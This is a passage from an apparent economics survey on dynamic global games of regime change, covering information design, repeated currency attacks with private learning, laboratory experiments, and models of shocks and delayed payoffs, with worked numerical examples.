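The method works because each group is small compared with the noise in the signals. A pass shows that the status quo has some strength left, but players can't tell from their signals whether one more group could defeat it. With only five groups, the probability of success could be as high as 0.44, so an attack could still occur in equilibrium. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the designer would need 93 groups.

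After the initial announcement, the designer only has to observe whether the status quo is still in place. She must report this honestly, but in some applications players can see it for themselves. Basak and Zhou apply the idea to a borrower who spreads repayment dates so that only a few lenders decide at a time whether to renew their loans.

### Early warnings

The method with groups assumes that players can't choose when to move. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, let players choose when to attack, if at all. The designer promises a "timely disaster alert", a prompt warning if a disaster is coming. They prove that the only rationalizable strategy is to wait for the alert, attack if it comes, and otherwise stay out. Disasters can still happen when fundamentals are weak, but panic no longer causes them.

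The result depends on two assumptions. Losses from delay must build up gradually, so that a short wait loses a player little. Players must also have some doubt about whether attacking is right, because a player who was certain would have no reason to wait for a warning.

The designer must be able to recognize an approaching disaster early and must commit to announcing it. The policy suits a designer who only wants to prevent avoidable disasters. As Basak and Zhou acknowledge, it doesn't suit one who wants to keep the attack small or delay it even when the disaster is inevitable, because the alert leads everyone to attack.

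### Promising information only if confidence falls

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) shows that a designer may not need to release any information as long as players do what she wants. In the model, a large population of identical players chooses between two actions, such as investing and staying out. Each player can switch actions only at random moments. Everyone has the same information about θ and sees how many others are investing.

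The designer sets a target path for total investment that rises as fast as players' chances to switch allow. She stays silent while investment is close to the target. If investment falls too far behind, she releases public news that is very likely to make players slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic.

Suppose a project is either good or bad, and players think it is good with probability 0.5. Investing is dominated if this probability is below 0.3 and dominant if it is above 0.8. The designer could release news that either raises the probability to 0.501 or lowers it to 0.4. Bayesian players' beliefs can't change on average, so the good news must arrive about 99 percent of the time.

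The argument that everyone invests starts just below 0.8. If investment falls short there, the news will probably raise the probability above 0.8, and everyone who can switch will then invest. A player choosing now wants to match those later players and may be unable to switch again for some time, so only investing makes sense. The same argument then applies at slightly lower probabilities, because news from there is likely to lead to a point where everyone invests. Repeating it extends the region where everyone invests down to 0.3.

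In a standard global game, deletion starts from both ends and meets at the risk-dominant cutoff. Here it starts only from the end that the designer prefers. Koh and colleagues prove that the designer can in this way make the largest implementable equilibrium unique, whether or not it is risk-dominant or best for the players. A cautious designer therefore does as well as an optimistic one in their setting. In the example with two investors, by contrast, caution reduced average investment from 1.9 to 1.5.

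If the players start out so pessimistic that investing is dominated, the designer has to give them information to get them to invest, and she should do so immediately. If they initially think the project has a 0.2 probability of being good, she can raise that to just above 0.3 about two times out of three, but otherwise they learn that the project is bad. Waiting makes it harder to persuade them, because players who stop investing in the meantime make investing less attractive to the rest.

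### Would the designer keep her promise?

A promise to release news may not be credible if the designer would regret keeping it. Suppose the bad news proved that the project was bad. If investment fell, she would rather stay silent than risk ending it for good. Koh and colleagues avoid this by making the news inconclusive. In the example, bad news lowers the probability only to 0.4, halfway to the point where investing becomes dominated, and further bad news would lower it to 0.35, halfway again. Investing can still be the only equilibrium after each step, so the designer loses nothing by keeping her promise. The policy remains optimal as play proceeds, except in some cases where she can only come arbitrarily close to the best result.

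Once the designer has chosen what kind of news to release, she still has to report it honestly. Koh and colleagues show that if investing isn't dominated at the start, even unverifiable announcements can work, but then there is also an equilibrium in which players ignore them.

The designer only needs to observe total investment, not who invests, and no player has to believe that their own choice will trigger the news. However, she must be able to respond before many players have switched. If they could all switch at once, they might all stop investing before her news arrived.

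With a finite number of players, investment sometimes falls behind the target by chance, so the designer occasionally has to release news. The designer can then guarantee the largest implementable equilibrium only approximately. Koh and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/9) for N players, so halving the bound takes 512 times as many players.

The result also requires a strong assumption about rationality. The designer releases news only after investment has fallen behind. In the model with a large population, this means that many players have already failed to act as the theory predicts. Even then, everyone must trust later players to reason correctly.

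## Learning that the status quo survived an attack

When players attack in small groups, learning that the status quo still stands can be enough to stop every later group from attacking. Each of those players has only one chance to attack, whereas speculators can attack a currency repeatedly and learn more about it between attacks. Angeletos and colleagues study a regime-change game with these two features and show that it can have many equilibria, even when private signals are precise enough to leave only one in the static game.

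### A game that continues until the status quo falls

As in the static game, θ comes from a normal prior with mean z and precision α, and it stays fixed throughout the game. In every period, each player receives a new private signal of θ with an independent normal error and decides whether to attack, with the same payoffs as in the static game. The game ends when the status quo falls. Until then, everyone can attack in each period, including players who lost the cost of attacking, c, in an earlier one.

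Players don't see how many others attacked. They learn only from their own signals and from the fact that the game is still going.

We can summarize all of a player's signals so far by their average, weighted by precision. The precision of this average, β_t, is the sum of the precisions of the individual signals. For example, if each signal's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of the average of nine signals has a standard deviation of about 0.17.

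Angeletos and colleagues assume that √β_t/α is at least 0.40 in every period, so a static game played in any one period would have a unique equilibrium. Any multiplicity must therefore come from repeating the game. They also assume that β_t eventually grows without limit.

A single player in a large population can't bring down the status quo or affect what others learn, so players have no strategic reason to attack early or hold back. They attack in exactly the periods when they think the attack will succeed with probability at least c.

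### Finding the equilibria one period at a time

Angeletos and colleagues look for monotone equilibria, in which a higher signal never makes a player more likely to attack. They show that each one consists of two cutoffs per period, k_t and θ_t. A player attacks in period t if their average signal is below k_t, and the status quo has fallen by the end of the period if its strength is at most θ_t.

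In the first period, θ₁ is the threshold of the static game. In any later period, players know that θ is above θ_{t−1}, because a weaker status quo would already have fallen. If some players attack in period t, the two conditions for an equilibrium are

θ_t = Φ(√β_t (k_t − θ_t))

and

1 − Φ(√(α + β_t) (m_t − θ_t)) / Φ(√(α + β_t) (m_t − θ_{t−1})) = c,

where m_t = (β_t k_t + αz)/(α + β_t) is the estimate of θ that a player at the cutoff would make from the signals and the prior alone.

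The first condition is the same as in the static game. The fraction in the second is the probability that θ is above θ_t, given that it is above θ_{t−1}, so the left-hand side is the probability that the attack succeeds. The denominator is the only change from the static game, where it equals 1.

We can construct every monotone equilibrium from these conditions. We first solve the static game for θ₁. In each later period, we either let nobody attack and keep θ_t = θ_{t−1}, or choose a solution of the two conditions with θ_t above θ_{t−1}, if there is one. The thresholds θ_t never fall, but the signal cutoffs k_t can move up and down, since players may stay out for several periods and then attack again.

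### Survival removes a dominance region

In the first period, as in the static game, deletion starts from both ends and leaves one threshold. Players with very low signals attack whatever others do, because they think the status quo will probably fall on its own.

After the first period, nobody has such a reason to attack. The status quo survived, so θ must be above θ₁, which is above 0. Everyone is certain of this, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. A player who expects nobody else to attack is therefore sure that an attack would fail, however low their signals are.

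As a result, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks after the first period. Deletion of dominated strategies can still start with players who have very high signals and stay out, but attacking is not dominant for any player.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004) explain in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, an earlier version of the article, that other equilibria can exist only if players receive new signals. Suppose players tried to coordinate on a threshold above θ₁ in the second period, with the same signals as before. In the first period, a player at the corresponding cutoff would have put the probability of success below c, because θ₁ was the only equilibrium threshold and higher thresholds made attacking unattractive. The player now also knows that the status quo is not among the weakest, which makes success even less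 likely, so the attack can't be part of an equilibrium.

### How new signals make another attack possible

New private signals make the news that the status quo survived matter less. Suppose that θ₁ is 0.1 and a player's signals average 0.4. If the signals are imprecise, the player might have thought θ could easily be below 0.1, and ruling this out raises the player's estimate considerably. If the signals are very precise, the player was already almost sure θ was close to 0.4, so survival adds almost nothing.

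As β_t grows, the probability of success for a player at the cutoff therefore approaches 1 − θ_t for any threshold θ_t above θ_{t−1}, as in the static game with very precise signals. This limit equals c when the threshold is 1 − c. If θ₁ is below 1 − c, a second attack with a threshold near 1 − c eventually becomes possible. If θ₁ is above 1 − c, a second attack eventually becomes impossible, because its threshold would have to be even higher than θ₁.

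A high prior mean makes players think that the status quo is strong, so the first attack is small and θ₁ is low. As private signals accumulate, players rely less on this prior and become more willing to attack. With a low prior mean, the first attack is large, and relying less on the prior makes players less willing to attack.

More precisely, θ₁ is below 1 − c exactly when

z > 1 − c + [(√(α + β₁) − √β₁) / α] × Φ⁻¹(1 − c).

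When c is 1/2, the last term is zero and the condition is simply that the prior mean is above 1/2.

### An example

Suppose attacking costs c = 0.5 and the prior has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.5. In every period, each player receives one new signal whose error also has standard deviation 0.5. The precision of the prior is then α = 4, the combined precision of a player's signals through period t is β_t = 4t, and √β_t/α is at least 0.5 in every period.

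In the first period, players attack if their signal is below −0.45, and the status quo falls if θ is at most 0.125. This threshold for θ is well below 1 − c = 0.5, so another attack must eventually become possible.

To find out when a second attack is possible, we can calculate the probability of success for a player at the cutoff for each possible second threshold. This probability is close to zero if the threshold is only slightly above 0.125, because few status quos are weak enough to fall but strong enough to have survived. It also approaches zero as the threshold approaches 1, because bringing down such a strong status quo requires nearly everyone to attack, including players with signals so high that they expect θ to be above 1. The probability is highest somewhere in between, and a second attack is possible only if this maximum is at least 0.5.

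The table assumes that nobody has attacked since the first period.

| Period | Standard deviation of error in average signal | Highest probability of success at the cutoff | Possible new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 36.9% | None |
| 4 | 0.25 | 42.5% | None |
| 8 | 0.18 | 49.6% | None |
| 9 | 0.17 | 50.8% | 0.30 and 0.39 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 61.1% | 0.19 and 0.46 |

From period 2 to period 8, the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody attacks. In period 9, there are three possible outcomes: no attack, an attack with a threshold of 0.30, or an attack with a threshold of 0.39.

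The lower of the two new thresholds, 0.30, is unstable. If players expected a threshold slightly above 0.30, a player at the corresponding cutoff would strictly prefer to attack, so the attack would grow until the threshold reached 0.39. If they expected one slightly below 0.30, the attack would shrink to nothing. The other two outcomes, a threshold of 0.39 and no attack, are stable.

A status quo with a strength of 0.3 survives the first period because only about 7 percent of players attack it. If the players coordinate on the threshold of 0.39 in period 9, about 61 percent attack and the status quo falls. Its strength hasn't changed between the two attacks, and the only public news the players have received is that it survived.

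A failed attack makes the next one harder. If the players use the threshold of 0.39 in period 9 and the status quo survives, no further attack is possible until about period 150, compared with about period 37 if they use the threshold of 0.30. Attacks within a period are strategic complements, but a larger attack that fails discourages attacks in later periods more, because surviving it is better evidence that the status quo is strong.

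With a prior mean of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the first threshold is 0.875. As signals become more precise, the threshold of the corresponding static game falls towards 0.5. Knowing that the status quo survived can only make players less willing to attack than they would be in that static game, so a second attack never happens.

### How many equilibria there are

Angeletos and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every prior mean. For given precisions and a given cost, there are three cutoffs for the prior mean, some of which may coincide:

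- At or below the lowest cutoff, there is a unique monotone equilibrium, with an attack only in the first period.
- Between the lowest and middle cutoffs, there are finitely many monotone equilibria, and in all of them attacks stop after some date.
- Above the middle cutoff, there are infinitely many equilibria.
- Above the highest cutoff, any number of attacks can also take place after any date.

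The middle cutoff is the value of z at which θ₁ equals 1 − c. When the cost is at most 1/2, all three cutoffs are equal. In the example, they are all 0.5, so with a prior mean of 0.7 there are equilibria with two, ten or a thousand attacks.

The cutoffs differ when the cost c is above 1/2. If c is 0.7 and the other parameters are as before, they are about 0.17, 0.19 and 0.30. With a prior mean of 0.25, a second attack can occur at any of infinitely many dates, but it may push the threshold above 1 − c = 0.3, after which a third attack may never be possible.

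There can be infinitely many equilibria only if the game could go on forever. If the game ends at a fixed date, there are finitely many, but we can make their number as large as we like by choosing a late enough date. Two periods are enough for more than one equilibrium if θ₁ is below 1 − c and the second signal is precise enough. In the example, another attack would be possible immediately if the second signal reduced the standard deviation of the combined error to 0.1.

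### What is still predictable

Some outcomes are still impossible under the theorem. If the prior mean is above the highest cutoff, as in the example, every possible threshold is below 1 − c, so any status quo stronger than 1 − c survives in every monotone equilibrium. If players knew θ exactly, a status quo of any strength up to 1 could fall.

| Strength of the status quo | Probability under the prior | What happens |
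|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.125 | 12.5% | Falls in the first period |
| From 0.125 to 0.5 | 22% | Depends on the equilibrium |
| Above 0.5 | 65.5% | Survives every attack |

Angeletos and colleagues conclude that the fundamental may predict whether a currency is eventually devalued but not when speculators attack it or how often. This fits the strongest and weakest status quos in the table, but not the middle group, whose fate is as unpredictable as the timing of the attacks. A status quo with a strength of 0.45 survives if players never attack again, but falls if they wait until period 25 and then coordinate on the threshold of 0.46.

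The timing of attacks is also constrained. A quiet phase, in which no attack can take place, always follows the largest attack possible in a given period. How long it lasts depends on how quickly private information arrives. It ends abruptly, because the smallest possible attack is not close to zero. In the example, one additional signal raises the largest possible threshold from 0.125 in period 8 to 0.39 in period 9. An unstable phase then begins, in which a change in what players expect of one another is enough to cause an attack.

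This pattern differs from two common explanations of crises. If players knew θ, a status quo of intermediate strength would always be vulnerable, so there would be no quiet phases. If each period had a unique equilibrium, a crisis would need a change in fundamentals or information, not just in expectations.

A central bank could try to prolong a quiet phase by raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive to bet against the currency. In the example, a cost just above 0.508 would rule out an attack in period 9, but by period 25 the cost would have to be above 0.611. If players never attacked, the cost would eventually have to reach about 0.875. The bank may therefore only postpone the attack. Raising interest rates may also reveal something about the bank's strength, but the calculation does not include this effect.

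### Public news and visible shocks

Multiplicity becomes more common if players also receive a noisy public signal of θ in every period. Angeletos and colleagues prove that the game then has several equilibria for any prior mean and any precisions, even if it lasts only two periods. Sufficiently bad news about the status quo makes another attack possible in any period after the first. But the players still know that the status quo survived, so they can also ignore the news and not attack.

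After a failed attack, players need worse news before they can attack again. Quiet and unstable phases still alternate, but their length now depends on chance. If θ lies between the current threshold and 1, someone who knew θ but had not seen the news could no longer be sure whether the status quo would survive the period.

The strength of the status quo can also change over time. In another version of the game, the status quo falls in period t if the share of attackers reaches θ plus a shock that everyone observes before deciding whether to attack. A mild negative shock can make an attack possible, and a positive one can end an unstable phase.

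A severe negative shock has a stronger effect, because it ensures that some players attack. Suppose players know that θ is above 0.125, and a shock of −0.3 arrives. The current strength could now be as low as −0.175, in which case the status quo would fall even if nobody attacked. The shock has therefore restored the dominance region that survival had removed, and players with low enough signals will attack whatever they expect others to do.

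Shocks of this kind don't interfere with learning, because players can allow for every past shock when they work out which values of θ the status quo could not have survived. The same is true if they observe each shock one period late, as in Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's (2007) *Supplement to "Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change"*. If the shocks are small enough, every equilibrium of the original game has a close counterpart in either version.

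### Shocks that nobody observes

If players never observe the shocks, survival no longer proves that θ is above a certain level, since a favorable shock may have saved a weak status quo. Suppose θ is −0.1, the shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, and nobody attacks. The status quo then has about a 2 percent chance of surviving, because the shock must be above 0.1. If it does survive, a player whose signals are extremely precise will conclude that a favorable shock saved it and that it is about 98 percent likely to fall in the next period, so this player will attack even if nobody else does.

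Some players at each end again have a dominant action, so the standard argument for uniqueness applies. If private signals are precise enough, only one outcome is possible in the second period, given what happened in the first.

However, signals may have to be extremely precise for this to happen. Angeletos and colleagues also prove that if the shocks are small enough, almost every equilibrium of the original game has a close counterpart over any fixed number of periods. The exceptions are borderline cases in which an attack is only just possible. In these counterparts, players with extremely low signals can launch small attacks during the quiet phases.

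The two results take limits in different orders. In the first, the size of the shocks is fixed while the private errors shrink to zero. In the second, the precision of private signals in each period is fixed while the shocks shrink to zero. With small but fixed shocks, better private information can therefore have opposite effects at different levels of precision:

| Private information in the second period | Outcomes in the second period |
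|---|---|
| Hardly better than in the first | One, with almost no attack |
| Considerably better | Several, if another attack becomes possible |
| Extremely precise | One |

More precise private signals can only help make the equilibrium unique in the static game, but in the dynamic game they also weaken the evidence from survival. A second attack can therefore become possible before the signals are precise enough to make it the only outcome. To apply the model to a real currency, we would need to know both how well informed speculators are and how much luck contributed to the currency's survival.

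The model becomes much harder to solve if the strength of the status quo follows a random walk and players receive private signals about it. A player's best estimate of today's strength no longer summarizes everything the player knows, because older signals also help show how strong the status quo was when it survived earlier attacks. Players would have to base their decisions on their entire history of signals. Angeletos and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing all the players with new ones each period. The new players know that the status quo has survived but have only one private signal each. When the changes in strength are small, this version also has equilibria close to the original ones.

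### When the regime also responds

In these games, the status quo has a strength but makes no decisions. *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024) adds a regime that can take costly measures to make it harder for citizens to coordinate a revolt. The regime acts only after a revolt has failed, and it can't commit in advance to doing so. New citizens replace the old ones each period.

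With complete information, this repeated game has many equilibrium payoffs, partly because of the citizens' coordination problem and partly because of the regime's incentives over time. Neither private signals nor the regime's concern for its reputation narrows the range much on its own. Together, they leave the regime with only one equilibrium payoff, the highest it could obtain. Repetition can therefore also help make the prediction unique if the regime can build a reputation during the game.

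### A laboratory test

Shurchkov (2008), in *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, tested a two-stage version of the dynamic game. Participants played in groups of 15, large enough for the predicted cutoffs to be almost the same as in a very large population. Each participant received a private signal about the strength of the status quo and decided whether to attack. If the status quo survived, participants could attack again in a second stage.

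The strength of the status quo varied, and coordination mattered when it was between 0 and 100. Attacking cost 20, 50 or 60, fixed for 20 rounds at a time. Shurchkov chose the prior and the signals so that the first stage had only one equilibrium and sufficiently precise new signals allowed another attack in the second. The participants also stated how many of the other 14 they expected to attack.

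The results matched the main predictions about learning. After a failed attack, participants became less willing to attack in the second stage. When new and more precise signals arrived, they became more willing again. Their expectations about what others would do changed in the same way, which supports the idea that the status quo's survival and new information affect behaviour partly through these expectations.

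But the participants attacked more than the theory predicts in the first stage, where there is only one equilibrium. They also overestimated how many others would attack, much like players with the sentiments of Izmalkov and Yildiz. These beliefs encouraged more people to attack, so they were partly self-fulfilling, which may have made it harder for the groups to learn to play the equilibrium.

The cost had a weaker effect than learning. Attacks were significantly smaller at a cost of 60 than at a cost of 20 for most strengths of the status quo. The differences between costs of 20 and 50 and between costs of 50 and 60 were not significant, even at the 10 percent level.

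A separate experiment in the thesis tested for multiplicity more directly by having an outsider with no information about the status quo make an announcement to the group. The announcement shouldn't matter if there is only one equilibrium, but if there are several, it could help players settle on one. Shurchkov found a significant effect only where the theory allows several equilibria. In those cases, the announcement significantly changed the probability of a successful attack (Shurchkov 2016, *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games*).

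This is better evidence of multiplicity than variation in the size of attacks, which could also come from mistakes or differences in beliefs. It is still indirect, because people may be more open to suggestions whenever they find a decision difficult. The evidence from second stages is also limited, because the weakest status quos usually fell in the first stage. Few participants with low signals therefore reached the second, and the groups had little opportunity to learn how to play it. Shurchkov also didn't pay participants for accurate predictions of what the others would do. Their predictions closely matched their own decisions, but this could partly be because people who had decided to attack assumed that others would too.

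## Gradual private learning and changing fundamentals

In the repeated attack game, everyone learns at the same moment that the status quo has survived, and this shared news allows multiple equilibria to return. When players learn only privately, or when the fundamental keeps changing, a game played over time can again have a single equilibrium, though not always the one the static game selects.

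### Payoffs that depend on past play

*Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) adds a delay to the large-population investment game. In each period, an investor gets θ − 1 plus the share of players who invested in the previous period. Banks face a similar delay, since a bank's reserves today depend on how many depositors have already withdrawn. θ stays fixed, players have a flat prior, and each receives a new private signal every period. They can switch actions freely, but they don't observe past payoffs or what others did after play began. As before, β_t is the combined precision of a player's signals up to period t.

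This game has only one equilibrium, because nobody has to guess what others are doing now. Everyone knows the share λ₀ who invested before period 1, so players invest in period 1 if they expect θ to be above 1 − λ₀. Their choices then determine what players should do in period 2, and so on. The equilibrium is unique even if everyone knows θ exactly. The remaining question is whether λ₀ still matters in the long run.

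Let k_t be the cutoff in period t. A player whose estimate of θ is exactly k_t knows that the others' estimates in the previous period had errors with variance 1/β_{t−1}. The player therefore expects a share Φ((k_t − k_{t−1})/s_t) of them to have invested, where s_t = √(1/β_{t−1} + 1/β_t). Setting the expected payoff to zero gives

k_t = k_{t−1} + s_t × Φ⁻¹(1 − k_t).

Suppose that everyone invested before period 1 and that players receive only one signal, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The cutoffs in successive periods then equal the lower bounds in successive rounds of deletion in the static investment game. Each period of play moves the cutoff as far as one round of reasoning would, and the cutoff ends up at 1/2.

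New signals slow this process. If players have very precise estimates, someone slightly above the previous cutoff is already confident that most others were above it too, so the cutoff barely moves. In the equation, better information makes s_t smaller, which shortens each step.

The factor Φ⁻¹(1 − k_t) is close to zero only when the cutoff is near 1/2. The cutoff can therefore converge to any other value only if the sum of the s_t is finite. If β_t grows like t^q, then s_t shrinks like t^(−q/2), and the sum is finite only when q is greater than 2.

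This is why the square of time is the dividing line in the main theorem of Koh and colleagues. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, players eventually take the risk-dominant action at almost every θ. If it grows faster, they eventually take the other action over some range of θ, unless λ₀ is exactly 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover growth at exactly the square of time, but the sum is infinite in that case too, so the cutoff still reaches 1/2.

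The table shows the cutoffs when everyone invested before period 1 and the first signal has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Period | No further signals | An equally precise signal every period | Precision doubles every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.391 | 0.318 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.327 |

If each player meets a random partner every period and the two tell each other everything they know, precision doubles each period. At θ = 0.4, almost everyone then keeps investing forever, whereas with one new signal per period most players stop investing from period 11 onwards.

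If the first signal has a standard deviation of 0.01 and precision doubles, the cutoff settles at about 0.07, close to 0, the cutoff if everyone knew θ from the start. Koh and colleagues prove that for any cutoff between 1 − λ₀ and 1/2, some pattern of learning leads to it as the final cutoff. Early signals matter most because their effects carry over into every later period.

Fast learning helps players if they start out investing, because they keep investing in projects with θ between 0 and 1/2. If few of them invest at first, fast learning hurts them, because they may stay out of projects with θ above 1/2.

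For initial play to persist, players must also learn a lot during the delay before others' actions affect their payoffs. If we keep the speed of learning in calendar time fixed and shorten the periods, play approaches that of a game without delay, where the cutoff is 1/2.

### Sudden changes without news

Even when learning is slow enough for players to end up choosing the risk-dominant action, its speed affects how gradual the shift looks to an outside observer. In an example from Koh and colleagues, θ is 0.6, 20 percent of players invested before period 1, and each player receives an equally precise signal every period. If the signal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the equations imply that 42 percent of players invest in period 1, 55 percent in period 3 and 84 percent in period 100.

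If the standard deviation is 0.01, almost nobody invests for about 250 periods, and then nearly everyone switches within about ten. By then the players have almost identical estimates, so the falling cutoff passes all of them at nearly the same time. No important news has arrived and the players have not jumped to another equilibrium, though an outside observer might suspect either.

### Choosing when to invest

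Players in that model can change their minds every period. In *Efficient Dynamic Coordination with Individual Learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2007), two players instead choose when to make an irreversible investment. The project fails if θ is at or below 0 and succeeds if θ is at or above 1. In between, it succeeds if both players invest before the game ends, even in different rounds. Each player receives a private signal in every round and doesn't see what the other does.

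Suppose an investor gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and both amounts shrink by 10 percent with each round of delay. Investing is worthwhile only if the probability of success is at least 2/3. If the project required both players to invest together in the last round, they would be playing a standard global game. A player at the cutoff would think the other invests with probability 1/2, which is too low, so with precise signals the project would fail at almost every θ below 1.

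If the players can invest at different times and the game is long enough, the project almost certainly succeeds at every θ above 0, because each player needs to be confident at only one moment.

Suppose θ is exactly at some level, and both players invest as soon as they are 97 percent sure that it is above that level. With a flat prior, a player has a 3 percent chance of being this sure in any given round. Rounds that are far enough apart are almost independent, because the later signals far outweigh the earlier ones. Over 200 such rounds, the chance that a player is this sure at least once is about 99.8 percent.

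Deletion starts at θ = 1, above which success is certain. The other player is also very likely to invest at some point when θ is slightly below 1. A player who is 97 percent sure that θ is above this lower level therefore expects success with a probability of about 0.97 × 0.998 = 0.968. Waiting gains the player nothing when this probability is above 0.967, so the player invests immediately. The same argument then applies at a slightly lower level, and repeating it extends investment down to 0.

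Here each player only needs to be confident that the other will eventually be confident, whereas a static game requires players to be confident that others are confident now. The eventual condition is much easier to meet. If the signals are very precise from the start, both players almost certainly invest in the first round.

The published version, *Dynamic coordination with individual learning* (Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart, 2012), gives more general conditions on how payoffs depend on timing. In long games, players invest whenever investing isn't dominated, provided that investing at different times doesn't reduce their payoffs too much. Under other conditions, they coordinate on the risk-dominant action, as they do when both must invest in the last round.

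Efficient investment also depends on which action is irreversible. The 2007 version points out that if success required both players to choose investment in every round, the project would fail at every θ below 1. A single moment of doubt would then ruin it, whereas irreversible investment needs only a moment of confidence.

### Shocks that everyone can see

A model can have a unique equilibrium even without private signals. In *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000), everyone sees the fundamental and knows what everyone else is doing. The fundamental follows a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and players can switch actions only at random moments.

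Their players are workers who choose between manufacturing and cottage production. Manufacturing becomes more productive as more people work in it, but it uses more oil. Suppose that cottage production is dominant when oil costs more than $1,000 a barrel, and that the price is now $999. If the price never changed, everyone could stay in manufacturing. But if the price fluctuates, a worker choosing now expects it to rise above $1,000 at times before she can switch again, and other workers will move to cottage production when it does. This makes cottage production the better choice at $999, then at $998, and so on. By the same reasoning, manufacturing is the better choice at very low prices, and then at successively higher ones.

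Frankel and Pauzner prove that the two processes meet, so the current oil price and size of each sector determine what every worker does. The proof first finds the boundary at which deletion from one side stops. It then slides a copy of this boundary in from the other side until some worker on the copy is indifferent. This worker and one on the original boundary at the same sector sizes expect the same future movements relative to their own boundaries. If the boundaries differed, one of the two workers would always face a more favourable oil price, so they couldn't both be indifferent. The boundaries must therefore coincide. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner later used a similar shift for static games with private signals.

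We can see what the shocks do by using the payoffs of the investment game. Let L be the share of players currently investing, and let a be the rate at which players discount the future divided by the rate at which chances to switch arrive. When the shocks are tiny, the formula of Frankel and Pauzner implies that players invest if

θ > 1/2 − (a/(a + 2)) × (L − 1/2).

If a = 1, the outcomes with and without shocks are as follows.

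| Share now investing | Several equilibria without shocks | Invest with tiny shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ between 0.67 and 1 | θ above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | θ between 0.33 and 0.67 | θ above 0.5 |
| 1 | θ between 0 and 0.33 | θ above 0.33 |

If nobody is investing yet, players start to invest at any θ where a general move to investment could have been an equilibrium without shocks. This is because tiny shocks near the boundary soon push the population towards one action or the other, and they push it towards investing with probability 1 − L. When nobody is investing, L is zero, so investment can only grow.

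History therefore still matters, but expectations no longer have an independent effect. As chances to switch become very frequent, a goes to zero and the cutoff becomes 1/2 for every L. Players then take the risk-dominant action whatever happened before. Koh and colleagues describe their own model as roughly the opposite, because its delayed effects make players think about past actions, while the infrequent chances to switch in this model make them think about future ones.

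The shocks need three properties. They must be able to carry the fundamental into both dominance regions, even if this is extremely unlikely soon. They must have some persistence, so that a price of $999 makes a price above $1,000 more likely in the near future. They must also arrive frequently. Over a short time h, Brownian motion typically moves the fundamental by an amount proportional to √h, while the share of players investing changes in proportion to h. If h is 0.0001, √h is 0.01, so the shocks have far more influence than the players' changes on which side of the boundary the population ends up on. If shocks were rare, the population could move so far from the boundary before the next shock that the shock couldn't bring it back.

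The equilibrium stays unique even if the fundamental occasionally makes large jumps, as long as it also has a continuously fluctuating part. A more serious limitation, which Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge, is that players must agree on the details of the random process and trust one another to make complicated calculations.

### Large shocks and crises

Frankel and Pauzner's model never has more than one equilibrium, so a change in expectations alone can't cause a crisis. In Morris and Yildiz's model it can, unless a large shock has left only one equilibrium.

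Each player's return from investing is x = y + σz, where y is the return everyone expected and z is a shock that has a common part and an individual part. A player who invests gets x − 1 plus the share of players who invest. Players see their own z but can't tell how much of it is common.

In one of their examples, chosen to make the calculation simple, individual shocks are uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose a player whose z is in this range believes there is an even chance that there was no common shock. A player whose z is outside the range knows that there was one and that it could have had any size.

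A player's rank belief, the probability that another player's shock was lower, is then 1/2 + z/2 inside the range and 1/2 outside it. A player with z = −0.5 thinks that the shock may have been mostly bad luck and that three quarters of the others did better. At z = −1, the player knows that the common shock was bad and thinks others are equally likely to have done better or worse.

Now let σ = 0.1, and compare two players whose returns are both 0.45.

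| Expected return y | Shock z | Current return x | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Invest or stay out |
| 0.55 | −1 | 0.45 | Stay out |

The second player originally expected a higher return but is the only one who must stay out. The rank belief is 1/2 after this shock and after any worse one, so deletion works as in a global game and rules out investment wherever the return is below 1/2. After the small shock, players can still justify investing because those near a lower cutoff expect most others to have done better.

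In this example, staying out is the only rationalizable action if the return has dropped by more than 0.05 to a level below 1/2, or if it is below 0.25 regardless of how it changed. By symmetry, a large positive shock can make investment the only outcome. Morris and Yildiz mention Mario Draghi's 2012 promise to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, which many commentators credit with moving the eurozone out of a bad equilibrium.

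The argument works only if common shocks have fatter tails than individual ones. If both were normal, players would attribute part of even a huge shock to their individual shocks, and their rank beliefs would not return to 1/2. Players who are unsure how volatile the economy is can have the required beliefs even if the common shock is normal, because they infer from a very large shock that volatility is high.

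Large shocks are therefore a different explanation for sudden crises than the gradual private learning of Koh and colleagues. In principle, data could help distinguish the two. In Morris and Yildiz's model, a crisis should follow a sharp change in fundamentals or a fall below a critical level, while private learning can produce a crisis when fundamentals haven't changed.

### When future payoffs depend on the equilibrium

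In many relationships, the main reason to cooperate today is the value of cooperating tomorrow. That value depends on which equilibrium the players expect to play later, so an economist can't take the payoffs of today's game as given.

*Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007) shows why this creates a problem for the standard theory. For any fixed payoffs, the cutoff approaches the risk-dominant one as the noise vanishes. But if future payoffs depend on how players behave at a given level of noise, today's payoffs change as the noise shrinks. We may then learn little from the limit for each fixed game about the game that players are in.

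He illustrates the problem with a principal who buys capital before two agents decide whether to cooperate. Suppose that for any fixed amount of capital, the agents' cutoff approaches 1/2 as the noise σ shrinks, but that for each σ, the cutoff is much lower when the amount is exactly 1 − σ. The principal might then keep choosing an amount close to 1, although in the limit capital has no effect and she should buy none.

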